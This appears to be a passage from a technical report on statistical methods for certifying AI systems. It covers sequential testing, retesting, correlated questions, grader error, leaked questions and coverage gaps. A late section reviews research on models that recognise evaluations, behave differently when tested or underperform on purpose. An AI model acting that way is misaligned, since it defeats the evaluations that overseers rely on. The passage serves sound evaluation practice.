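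A company that trains many versions of a model and releases the ones that pass faces these odds routinely. Pollanen considers 1,000 flawed versions for every 10 good ones. For 99% of released versions to be good, a flawed version must pass at no more than a ten-thousandth of the rate of a good one. The company can achieve this by requiring each version to pass several tests of the same quality. If each test misses a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a good version 5% of the time, and the tests err independently, eight tests are enough, and 66% of the good versions pass all eight. But tests tend to miss the same flaws. In Pollanen's model, a hidden score decides the result of each test. If the correlation between these scores is 0.5, the company would need 5,182 tests and would keep fewer than one good version in ten.

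An evaluator can also estimate the share of false certificates afterwards, by testing certified systems on fresh questions. Wagner did a version of this by randomly splitting the data 100 times for each model and repeating the whole procedure. The smallest model received a certificate in 18 of the 100 repetitions, and an 8-billion-parameter model in 68. Among the certificates issued, the rate of answers to unanswerable questions never exceeded its limit on the held-out questions, and the rate of wrong answers exceeded its limit in at most 1 of 18. The repetitions reuse the same few hundred questions, so they are weaker evidence than 100 new samples. They are also of little use to a school choosing among unfamiliar vendors, because the share of qualified systems among those vendors may be quite different.

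## Stopping early, retesting and reusing questions

Every bound so far assumes that the tester chooses the number of questions in advance and asks them all before giving a verdict. In practice, testers grade answers as they arrive. If the assistant gives one ridiculous answer among its first 2,995, the tester may be tempted to ask more questions to see whether its record improves. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* (Albers, 2019) describes the same habit among researchers, who add measurements until a result becomes significant, and warns that it raises the rate of false positives.

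### How repeated looks raise the error

Suppose the assistant's true rate of ridiculous answers is just above the limit of 0.001. Under the exact binomial bound, it passes if it gives no ridiculous answers to 2,995 questions, at most one to about 4,740, or at most two to about 6,290. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the assistant. A tester who tries them in turn on the same growing sample, stopping at the first pass, gives the assistant several chances to pass.

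To pass at the second look but not the first, the assistant must give exactly one ridiculous answer among the first 2,995 (a 15% chance) and none among the next 1,745 or so (17%). This adds 0.15 × 0.17, or about 2.6%, to the original 5%. The error continues to grow with each look:

| Look | Questions so far | Ridiculous answers allowed | Chance that the assistant has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0 | 5.0% |
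| 2 | 4,740 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 6,290 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 7,750 | 3 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 9,150 | 4 | 11.9% |

Average scores have the same problem. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rate for a two-sided 5% test repeated at equal intervals: 8% if the test is run twice, 14% if five times, 19% if ten times and 53% if a thousand times. With unlimited repeats the error rate reaches 100%, but only for a system exactly at the passing grade. If a system is clearly below the passing grade, its average eventually settles below it too, and further questions stop helping the system pass.

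Restarting the count after every ridiculous answer removes even that protection. The tester now waits for 2,995 clean answers in a row, however many failed runs come first. Each run has the same small chance of success, so any system that sometimes gives a clean answer will pass eventually. For a system with ridiculous rate r, the average wait for m clean answers in a row is

((1 − r)^(−m) − 1) / r questions.

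With m = 2,995, the expected number of questions is about 19,000 at an error rate of 0.001 and 200,000 at 0.002. At 0.01 it is about a thousand trillion, so a system with that error rate would practically never pass. But a vendor with an automatic grader could easily run 200,000 questions and publish only the last 2,995.

### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks and divide δ among them. If the chance of a wrong pass at look k is at most its share δ_k, the chance of a wrong pass at one or more looks is at most δ, as in the Bonferroni correction. With five equal shares of 1%, a clean run has to last 4,603 questions instead of 2,995.

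Dividing the allowed error equally among the looks is stricter than necessary, because successive looks use many of the same answers. Pocock calculates that five looks can each use a significance level of 1.58% if the scores are roughly normal. A trial with five looks may need up to 21% more patients than a trial with one. But when the treatments differ by as much as the trial was designed to detect, the five-look trial stops early often enough to need 31% fewer patients on average. Planning more than five looks adds little benefit.

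Ridiculous answers are too rare for the normal approximation, but the tester can calculate the error exactly. Suppose the assistant passes if its first 3,218 answers are clean. If exactly one is ridiculous, the tester continues to 5,773 questions and passes the assistant if there are no more. For a system at the limit, the error is

0.999^3,218 + 3,218 × 0.001 × 0.999^5,772 = 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.050.

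A good system, with a true rate of 0.0001, passes this test 91% of the time and needs about 3,700 questions on average. It passes the single-look test, which allows one ridiculous answer in 4,740 questions, 92% of the time. The planned second look therefore saves roughly 1,000 questions on average and barely lowers a good system's chance of passing.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* lets the tester look after every answer. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. The tester picks two rates, the limit r₀ and a lower rate r₁ that a good system should achieve, and calculates how much better r₁ explains the answers. After n questions with k ridiculous answers, the ratio is

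(r₁/r₀)^k × ((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))^(n − k).

The system passes when the ratio reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for the school. The tester stops without a certificate if the ratio falls to β, the permitted chance of turning away a system whose rate is r₁. (Wald's own boundaries, (1 − β)/δ and β/(1 − δ), are slightly less strict and only approximately correct.)

With r₀ = 0.001 and r₁ = 0.0001, each clean answer raises the ratio by 0.09% and each ridiculous answer divides it by ten. A clean run passes after 3,327 questions, 11% more than the fixed test requires. Each ridiculous answer adds about 2,560 questions to that total.

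The ratio behaves like the stakes in the betting method for several pools. If the true rate is exactly r₀, the ratio does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A higher chance would push its average above the starting value of 1. This is *Ville's inequality*, which extends Markov's inequality from the chance of a large value at one sample size to the chance of ever reaching one.

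The choice of r₁ affects which good systems pass. A system with a rate of 0.0005 meets the school's limit, but this test will usually fail it because the ratio tends to fall for any rate above about 0.0004. When the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, Wald's procedure still ends with probability 1, because the ratio fluctuates enough to cross one of the boundaries. With β = 0.05, the test takes only about 6,000 questions on average at the rate where the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it says that the procedure must continue forever in this case.

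### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A *confidence sequence* gives a bound after every question, with a probability of at most δ that any of the bounds is ever wrong. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that, for a lower bound on scores from 0 to 1, becomes

average − 0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / n).

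The double logarithm widens the margin to allow for unlimited looks at the results, and it grows extremely slowly. After 3,000 questions the margin is 0.036, compared with 0.022 for Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed sample size. The school's assistant, which averaged 0.885, would have a lower bound of 0.849 and still pass.

Howard and colleagues recommend other versions that are tighter but need a computer, and show that their intervals can be less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower confidence sequences by betting separately against every possible average. The bets adapt to how much the scores vary, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use.

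When testing whether the rate of ridiculous answers is below the limit, the tester can avoid choosing r₁ by averaging Wald's ratio evenly over all rates below the limit. The upper bound after n clean answers is then about 4.5/n instead of 3/n. The table compares the plans for the school's limit of 0.001. Its last column gives the chance that a good system, with a true rate of 0.0001, passes with at most one ridiculous answer.

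| Plan | Questions needed, none ridiculous | Questions needed, one ridiculous | Chance that a good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, none allowed | 2,995 | Cannot pass | 74% |
| One look, one allowed | 4,740 | 4,740 | 92% |
| Two planned looks | 3,218 | 5,773 | 91% |
| Wald's test, r₁ = 0.0001 | 3,327 | 5,885 | 90% |
| Confidence sequence | 4,510 | 6,850 | 86% |

Under the last two plans, the good system can still pass after giving more ridiculous answers, so its eventual chance of passing is higher. The confidence sequence needs about 50% more questions than the fixed test if the system gives no ridiculous answers. A tester who can describe a good system in advance should therefore use Wald's test or two planned looks.

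If there are several pools, the tester can draw each question from the mixture, and all these calculations apply unchanged. Wald's test and the averaged ratio also work if the tester draws questions in blocks of ten, each with six arithmetic questions, three chemistry and one law, and checks the results only at the end of a block.

A tester may keep the highest lower bound seen so far, since all the bounds hold simultaneously. This assumes the system stays the same. If a vendor updates the model during the test, the highest lower bound may exceed the current upper bound, which Howard and colleagues note is a likely sign of drift.

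### A theorem that applies "at every point"

Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe an online version of their test, in which the system may offer explanations along the way and the tester updates the bounds after each one. They write that their second theorem, which gives credit for explanations, applies "at every point in this process".

If the tester chooses the number of questions in advance, whether 1,000 or 2,000, the verdict is wrong with probability at most δ. This guarantee doesn't hold if the tester stops because the system has just passed.

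Their basic procedure can lead to the same mistake because it calls for a larger sample when the result is inconclusive. Under their Chernoff bound, to pass at the school's limit, a system must give no ridiculous answers to 2,995 questions, or only one to about 5,740. If the tester extends the sample after one ridiculous answer, a system just over the limit passes 6.0% of the time rather than 5%. The excess is small because the Chernoff bound is conservative once there has been a ridiculous answer, but further extensions add to it.

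The remark becomes correct if a confidence sequence replaces the functions L and U. Howard and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering all sample sizes at once is equivalent to a guarantee at any stopping point, including one chosen in hindsight.

### Savings on language models

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to the recorded answers of 206 models that process images and text. They stopped each evaluation once the model's score was known to within 2.5 points, using 80% fewer questions than the full benchmark of 14,400. A tester could have obtained much of this saving by planning a smaller fixed sample, because the benchmark is larger than that precision requires.

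Their model-selection experiment is closer to a certificate. They discarded models as soon as the evidence put them below 60 points, and measured the others to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% when they measured every model to the same precision. When they compared pairs of models, they usually saved at least 60% of the questions if the scores differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the full set if the scores were less than 1.2 points apart. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also concludes that sequential methods in general may need almost the whole benchmark to separate close models.

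*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also applies Wald's test to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and are expensive to run. It reports 78% fewer trials in experiments on whether an agent had got worse after a change, but its cost discussion uses a figure of about 50%. It estimates that a fixed-size check of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent, so a 50% reduction would save about $12,500 to $37,500.

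Choosing questions adaptively may add little. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to pick informative questions from a fixed set, but uniform random sampling sometimes produced narrower confidence sequences than their adaptive rules.

### Testing a revised system

When a system fails, the vendor will usually revise it and resubmit it. Each new version adds another chance of false certification, just as each extra assistant did when the school tested 20. A school that wants at most a 5% chance of ever certifying a bad version from this vendor must therefore split δ = 0.05 across all the attempts.

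If the number of attempts has a maximum J, each attempt can have δ/J. With no maximum, attempt j can have δ/(j(j + 1)), because the total of these shares never exceeds δ. Under this second rule, the first attempt needs 3,688 clean answers, the second 4,786 and the third 5,478. The requirement rises even if the vendor has fixed the problem, which gives vendors a reason to test privately before they apply.

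*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shares an error level in this way among successive revisions of a program that improves itself. In each round the program proposes several edited versions, and the method decides whether any of them beats the current one on a fixed set of tasks. It reads the scores in random order, uses earlier rounds to predict them, and stops when it has enough evidence to decide. In six recorded runs of a small language model rewriting its own instructions, the method decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores.

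The program can be tested on the same tasks in every round because the guarantee covers only its accuracy on that fixed set, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The school's certificate concerns generalized accuracy, so reused questions are no longer useful once developers have seen the results. The questions were a random sample when the first version answered them, but the developers of the second version knew which ones the first had got wrong and may have corrected only those answers.

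Developers can fit a test without seeing any of its questions. Suppose they try 100 variants of a system on the same 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and keep the variant with the highest score. If every variant has a true average just below 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 50% chance that at least one scores high enough for its Chernoff lower bound to reach 0.8. Real variants tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect.

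### Fresh and hidden questions

Drawing new questions after the developer has frozen the new version restores the original guarantee. New arithmetic questions cost almost nothing, but an expert must write and grade new law questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham list such retesting as one reason human grading becomes prohibitively expensive.

The alternative is a *sequestered* set, which the tester keeps hidden and uses for several versions. How long the set stays usable depends on how much the tester reveals. If the vendor hears only "not passed", and testing ends at the first pass, the only information about the questions that can influence the third version is that the first two failed. The vendor's plan therefore leads to just one possible third version, and the tester can divide δ equally among three attempts. A hidden set of 4,093 questions is enough if a version must give no ridiculous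 answers to pass.

Reporting scores requires a much larger hidden set. If the tester announces one of ten score bands after each failure, the vendor could respond with any of ten second versions and 100 third versions. The same argument must then cover 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 possible versions, which takes about 7,700 hidden questions. In either case, someone still has to grade each version's answers, so reusing a hidden set saves only the work of writing new questions.

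The questions must also stay hidden during the test. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question as the tester asks it. Questions that leak into training data also cause problems, even if nobody meant to cheat.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on sequestered data. Organizations can submit a model for testing or contribute a dataset and a task, which stay inaccessible to others. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks, all of which combine text and images: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events. NIST posts the results for every submitted system with the organization's name, which makes it harder to publish only the successful attempts.

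The programme is still small. It launched with results from a single model, and its planned leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). Keeping the data hidden does not make it representative, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. The size of each set also matters. Even if the 641 quantum-dot trials were a random sample from a well-defined scope, finding no ridiculous answers would only show that the rate of such answers is below about 0.0047, nearly five times the school's limit.

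## When questions are related, leaked or wrongly graded

The calculations so far assume that the tester drew every question independently, that the grades are right, that the system had not seen the questions before, and that it treats a test like any other conversation. If any of these assumptions is false, the formulas can give a wrong result that looks just as precise. This usually affects the ridiculousness limit most, because an error of half a percent hardly changes an average but is five times the limit of 0.001.

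### Related questions

Draws are independent if the tester picks each question separately, even if the scope contains fifty phrasings of the same sum. They are not independent when questions enter the sample in groups, such as ten questions about one court case. A system that misreads the case may get all ten wrong, so the tester learns less from those ten scores than from scores on ten different cases.

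Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction that social scientists use for grouped data:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. If the scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel if the scores are unrelated.

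Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each maths problem in ten languages. The square of the ratio between the two errors is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

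| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

Ten translations of an MGSM problem provide less information about a system's accuracy than three separate problems. When questions come in groups of equal size m and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The MGSM figure therefore implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem.

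Suppose the school's 300 law questions consisted of ten questions on each of 30 cases, with the same design effect as MGSM. Their effective sample size would be 85. The lower bound on the law average would drop from 0.530 to about 0.47, so the assistant would no longer meet a minimum of 0.5 for every pool. The 0.47 bound is not guaranteed, because it relies on an estimated design effect. If the tester chose the cases at random, they can get a guaranteed lower bound of 0.38 by treating the 30 case averages as the sample.

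If a system gives no ridiculous answers in a test, the clustered standard error is zero, so it can't be used to bound the rate of such answers. In the worst case, a system that answers one question about a case ridiculously does the same for every question about that case. Ten questions from each of 300 cases, with no ridiculous answers, then show only that the rate is below 0.0099, ten times the bound from 3,000 independent questions. The simplest fix is to ask one question per case and use more cases.

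*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models the grouping directly. Its Bayesian method treats runs as nested in questions, questions in topics and topics in subjects, and uses data from other groups to help estimate each one. The method can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but its intervals, like other Bayesian intervals, don't give the guarantee a certificate needs.

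### Repeated runs

Asking the same question again is an extreme case of asking a related one. If the tester asks n questions K times each, Miller shows that the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the expected scores from question to question, and W is the average variance among answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only the second term.

In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while using the extra answers on new questions instead would cut it by half. Even unlimited repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds.

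A tester who pools repeated answers as if they were independent overstates the precision. With 300 such questions and ten answers to each, pooling gives a standard error of 0.009, but the true one is 0.018. The tester can correct this by averaging the ten answers to each question and treating the 300 averages as the sample.

Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent. Doing so measures a different system from the one people will use. If the chance of a right answer to a true-or-false question ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score is 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to 3/4.

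Repeating tasks can still help when the target is a fixed benchmark. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, studied this with recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The target for each of 16 model configurations was the average over 4,400 runs, five on each of 880 tasks. Their design used 1,100 of those runs, one from every task and a second from 220 randomly chosen tasks. The comparison design drew 1,100 runs at random from all 4,400.

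One run per task may estimate the average very well, but the accuracy of that estimate can't be judged without repeats, because the other four runs might have gone differently. If the 220 repeats rarely disagree with the runs they are paired with, the unseen runs can't change the average much. At the same 95% confidence level, the intervals were narrower in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

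The result doesn't hold for every kind of run. The new intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions for agent tasks with up to two episodes, and in only 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. The result also applies only to accuracy on those 880 benchmark tasks. For the school's certificate, it would be better to collect the 220 further answers from 220 new questions.

### Grading errors

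Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers as ridiculous and scores them 0. The assistant's average falls from 0.885 to about 0.881, which still easily meets the condition on average score. But 3,000 answers will contain about 15 false flags, and eight flags are enough to fail a system. An assistant that never gives a ridiculous answer would therefore fail about 98% of the time. For it to have a 90% chance of completing 2,995 answers without a false flag, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about one answer in 28,000.

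Missed ridiculous answers have a smaller effect, but it favours the vendor. If a grader misses a fifth of ridiculous answers, 3,000 answers with no flags limit the rate of *flagged* answers to 0.0010. Since only 80% of ridiculous answers are flagged, the bound on the rate of ridiculous answers is 0.0010/0.8 = 0.00125. The school would need 3,744 answers without a flag, instead of 2,995, to meet its limit.

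An expert can correct false flags cheaply by rechecking every flagged answer; 15 rechecks at $10 each cost $150. Misses are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers that the grader accepted. The tester can estimate the grader's catch rate by planting answers known to be ridiculous and counting how many it catches, though planted answers may be easier to spot than real ones. The tester must also set aside part of δ for the uncertainty in this estimate.

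The result also depends on the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge whether 141 responses were safe, varying the instructions and the temperature, for a total of 50,760 judgments. The graders' disagreements about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for about 4%. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value only 80% of the time. The remedy is to use several graders. Adding questions makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around a value that depends on which grader the tester chose.

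### Correcting an automated grader

To save on human grading, testers increasingly use a language model as the grader. For right-or-wrong marking there is a standard correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* of 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt to this use. Let θ be the true share of right answers, a the chance that the grader accepts a right answer (its *sensitivity*) and b the chance that it rejects a wrong one (its *specificity*). The share of answers it accepts is then

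p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

If the grader accepts 85% of answers, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, the corrected share is 0.75/0.85 = 0.882. To estimate a and b, people grade a separate set of answers that the machine has also graded. With m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones in that set, the standard error is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁ ) / (a + b − 1).

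Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples. With 3,000 machine-graded answers and 200 human-graded answers of each kind, the standard error is 0.018. It would still be 0.016 if the machine graded infinitely many answers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human-graded set, so grading more answers by hand would reduce it more than grading more by machine.

The correction rests on several assumptions:

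- The human grades are right.
- The human-graded set is independent of the test sample, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly.
- The grader has the same error rates in both sets. The mix of right and wrong answers may differ, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The correction assumes that these rates held across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

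Using a grader's error rates from one model's answers to correct another model's score can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the denominator of the formula, a + b − 1, for the grader Mistral Large on biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In biology, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. A tester should therefore measure the grader's error rates on answers from the system being tested.

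Error rates can differ between subjects too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates them separately for each group of answers, corrects each group's result and combines the results with weights. The paper groups answers by the grader's confidence, but the school could group them by its three pools instead. The paper also restricts the error rates to a plausible range. This reduces the average squared error but can introduce bias, so it suits research better than certification.

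For graded averages, the tester can correct the result without using error rates. As in the design mentioned earlier, people regrade a random sample of the answers the machine graded. The tester then adds the average difference between the two grades (human minus machine) to the machine's average. This correction requires only that the regraded answers are chosen at random and that the human grades are sound. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version remained reliable even with poor graders.

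None of these corrections rescues the ridiculousness limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit R on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate of flags:

converted limit = f + (c − f) × R,

where f is the rate of false flags and c is the share of real failures that the grader catches. With f = 0.005, c = 0.8 and R = 0.001, the converted limit is 0.0058. A flawless assistant has a flag rate of 0.0050, so the tester must tell 0.0050 from 0.0058. Under their rule, the assistant can have at most 10 flags in 3,000 answers, when it will have 15 on average. It would pass about 12% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 73,000 machine-graded answers, even if the tester knew f and c exactly.

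In practice the tester has to estimate f. After 3,000 human-graded answers, the standard error of that estimate is 0.0013, which is larger than the gap of 0.0008. But 3,000 human grades are already enough to certify the assistant without the machine, if none of the answers is ridiculous. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a failure limit of 25%, where false flags do far less damage. At a limit of 0.001, it is much better to have human graders recheck the flags than estimate f.

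### Leaked questions

If test questions leak into a system's training data, its scores on the pool rise more than its scores on other questions. Suppose a system averages 0.78 on new questions but has seen a fifth of the pool and answers that fifth perfectly. Its average over the pool is 0.824. If it scores that average on a sample of 3,000 questions, the lower bound is 0.807 and the system passes, although its average on new questions is below the passing grade. A larger sample would make this wrong verdict more likely. The school's law questions are more at risk of leaking than its sums, because the experts who wrote them may have published them.

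Testers can look for a leak by rewording the questions. In the CleanScore audit, Opoku and Banahene wrote two new versions of each public question, keeping its facts and answer, and compared a model's accuracy on the old and new wordings. Since a rewrite may be harder than the original, they also reworded a control set of questions that had never been public and made the same comparison. They audited five open models on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The estimated advantage of the public wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and no model met their criteria for claiming a leak.

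This is weak evidence that the models were clean. In simulations with a planted advantage of ten points, the same criteria detected it in only 5% of the maths audits and 11% of the science audits. Opoku and Banahene then deliberately leaked questions by training four small models on the public wording of 100 maths problems, four times each. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, compared with problems that had not leaked. Comparing the two wordings shows only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

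In an experiment, training one model on the science questions and the text of their correct options raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original versions and by 51 points on versions that reworded the question but kept the options. The audit would therefore have shown a slight disadvantage for the public wording. When the options were new as well, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

If an audit finds evidence of leaked questions, that is a good reason to discard the pool, provided the rewritten questions are no harder than the originals. A negative result can't show that the pool is free of leaks. The reliable fix is to write new questions or keep a set secret.

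### Questions missing from the pool

A random sample represents only the pool it comes from, so Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the match between test inputs and real use as a separate requirement from sample size. A third requirement is that good performance extends beyond the questions in the test.

A test can easily omit obvious questions. The earlier arithmetic example draws two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000. The chance that both are below 10 is about one in ten billion, so no feasible test would include 2 + 2. Pupils ask for such sums all the time, but a system that gave absurd answers to all of them could still pass with a near-perfect score.

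Let ε be the share of real questions that the pool leaves out. Without any evidence about those questions, the tester has to allow for the worst:

- average in real use ≥ (1 − ε) × lower bound from the pool
- rate of ridiculous answers in real use ≤ (1 − ε) × upper bound from the pool + ε

If the pool omits 2% of real questions, the school's lower bound on the average falls from 0.870 to 0.853, which still passes comfortably. The upper bound on the ridiculous rate rises from 0.001 to 0.021. Even an infinite sample with no ridiculous answers would only lower it to 0.02.

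A tester can look for omissions by comparing the pool with a log of real questions. Topics are the first thing to check, but phrasing can differ too, because users misspell words, leave out information and refer to earlier messages, all of which are rare in exam questions. If the comparison reveals a gap, the missing questions can form a new pool with its own weight. Proving that the gaps are small enough is much harder. To show that less than 0.1% of real questions fall outside the pool, the tester would need 2,995 random questions from the log, all covered by the pool, so it would be simpler to use those questions as the test.

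### Models that recognize a test

Even a perfectly representative set of questions may not elicit everyday behaviour if the system can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model scored highest. A 2025 study they cite found scores up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

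These figures show what models can do when asked directly. The method assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and the real conversations it uses come from public collections that may not resemble a company's traffic.

Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are usually rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that for 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of reasoning traces treated the task as an evaluation in any condition. But such remarks are common in some settings. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

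A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of all six open models they examined distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no verbal sign of this, and the activations hardly predicted which outputs would contain one. A tester who searches the reasoning traces for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases.

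It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Most of this research concerns safety and honesty, so it is uncertain how far it applies to questions about chemistry or law. Even so, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

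The certificate can mislead if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose it recognizes nine test questions in ten and never gives ridiculous answers to those. Only about 300 of the 3,000 answers then reflect its everyday behaviour, so a test with no ridiculous answers limits their everyday rate to about 0.01 instead of 0.001. If the system recognizes every question, the test provides no evidence about everyday behaviour, whatever the sample size. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information, arguing that if a single strategy governs all the answers in a test, additional questions can reveal no more than that strategy allows. The error can go in either direction, since a model might also do worse on purpose when it detects a test.

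Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results with a measure of how recognizable the test is. A tester with access to the model's internals may also be able to reduce the effect of that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A tester without such access can take questions from real logs and send them in the usual format through the usual channel. The school can also grade a random sample of the answers the assistant has already given to pupils.

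## How an explanation can replace questions: the calculation

About 120 of the 2,995 answers that the school has to grade would be enough to establish the average. The rest are needed to check the ridiculousness limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to shorten the test by asking the system to explain its answers. A pupil who multiplies 47 by 36 correctly has answered one question. If she also writes out the steps of long multiplication, and really follows them, her teacher knows how she would do on every other product without setting any.

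An explanation in this sense has to state an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a look-up in a definite table. The *covered questions* are those that the procedure would answer. If a system says that John works for Acme and cites Acme's staff database, the same look-up shows whether any other person works there. Fluent reasons that don't state such a procedure are not enough. In a ChatGPT session from November 2023 that Leyton-Brown and Shoham reprint, the model inferred which of two events started first from the order in which they ended, then reversed its answer when the user asked if it was sure. The facts in the question didn't settle which started first. Nobody could work out from those replies how the model would handle the next question of that kind.

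### Procedure 5.1

Suppose the system offers several procedures that cover separate parts of the scope. Procedure i covers a share p_i of the scope and earns the same score s_i on every question it covers. Let r_i be 1 if that score is 0, and 0 otherwise. The remainder is a share u = 1 − Σ p_i of the scope. The tester draws n random questions from the remainder only, and finds an average score x and a share z of ridiculous answers.

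With L and U the Chernoff bounds as before, the system passes if both of these hold:

- Σ p_i s_i + u × L(x, n, δ) ≥ passing grade
- Σ p_i r_i + u × U(z, n, δ) ≤ ridiculousness limit

It fails if either of these holds:

- Σ p_i s_i + u × U(x, n, δ/2) < passing grade
- Σ p_i r_i + u × L(z, n, δ/2) > ridiculousness limit

Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Theorem 2 states that a verdict reached this way is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

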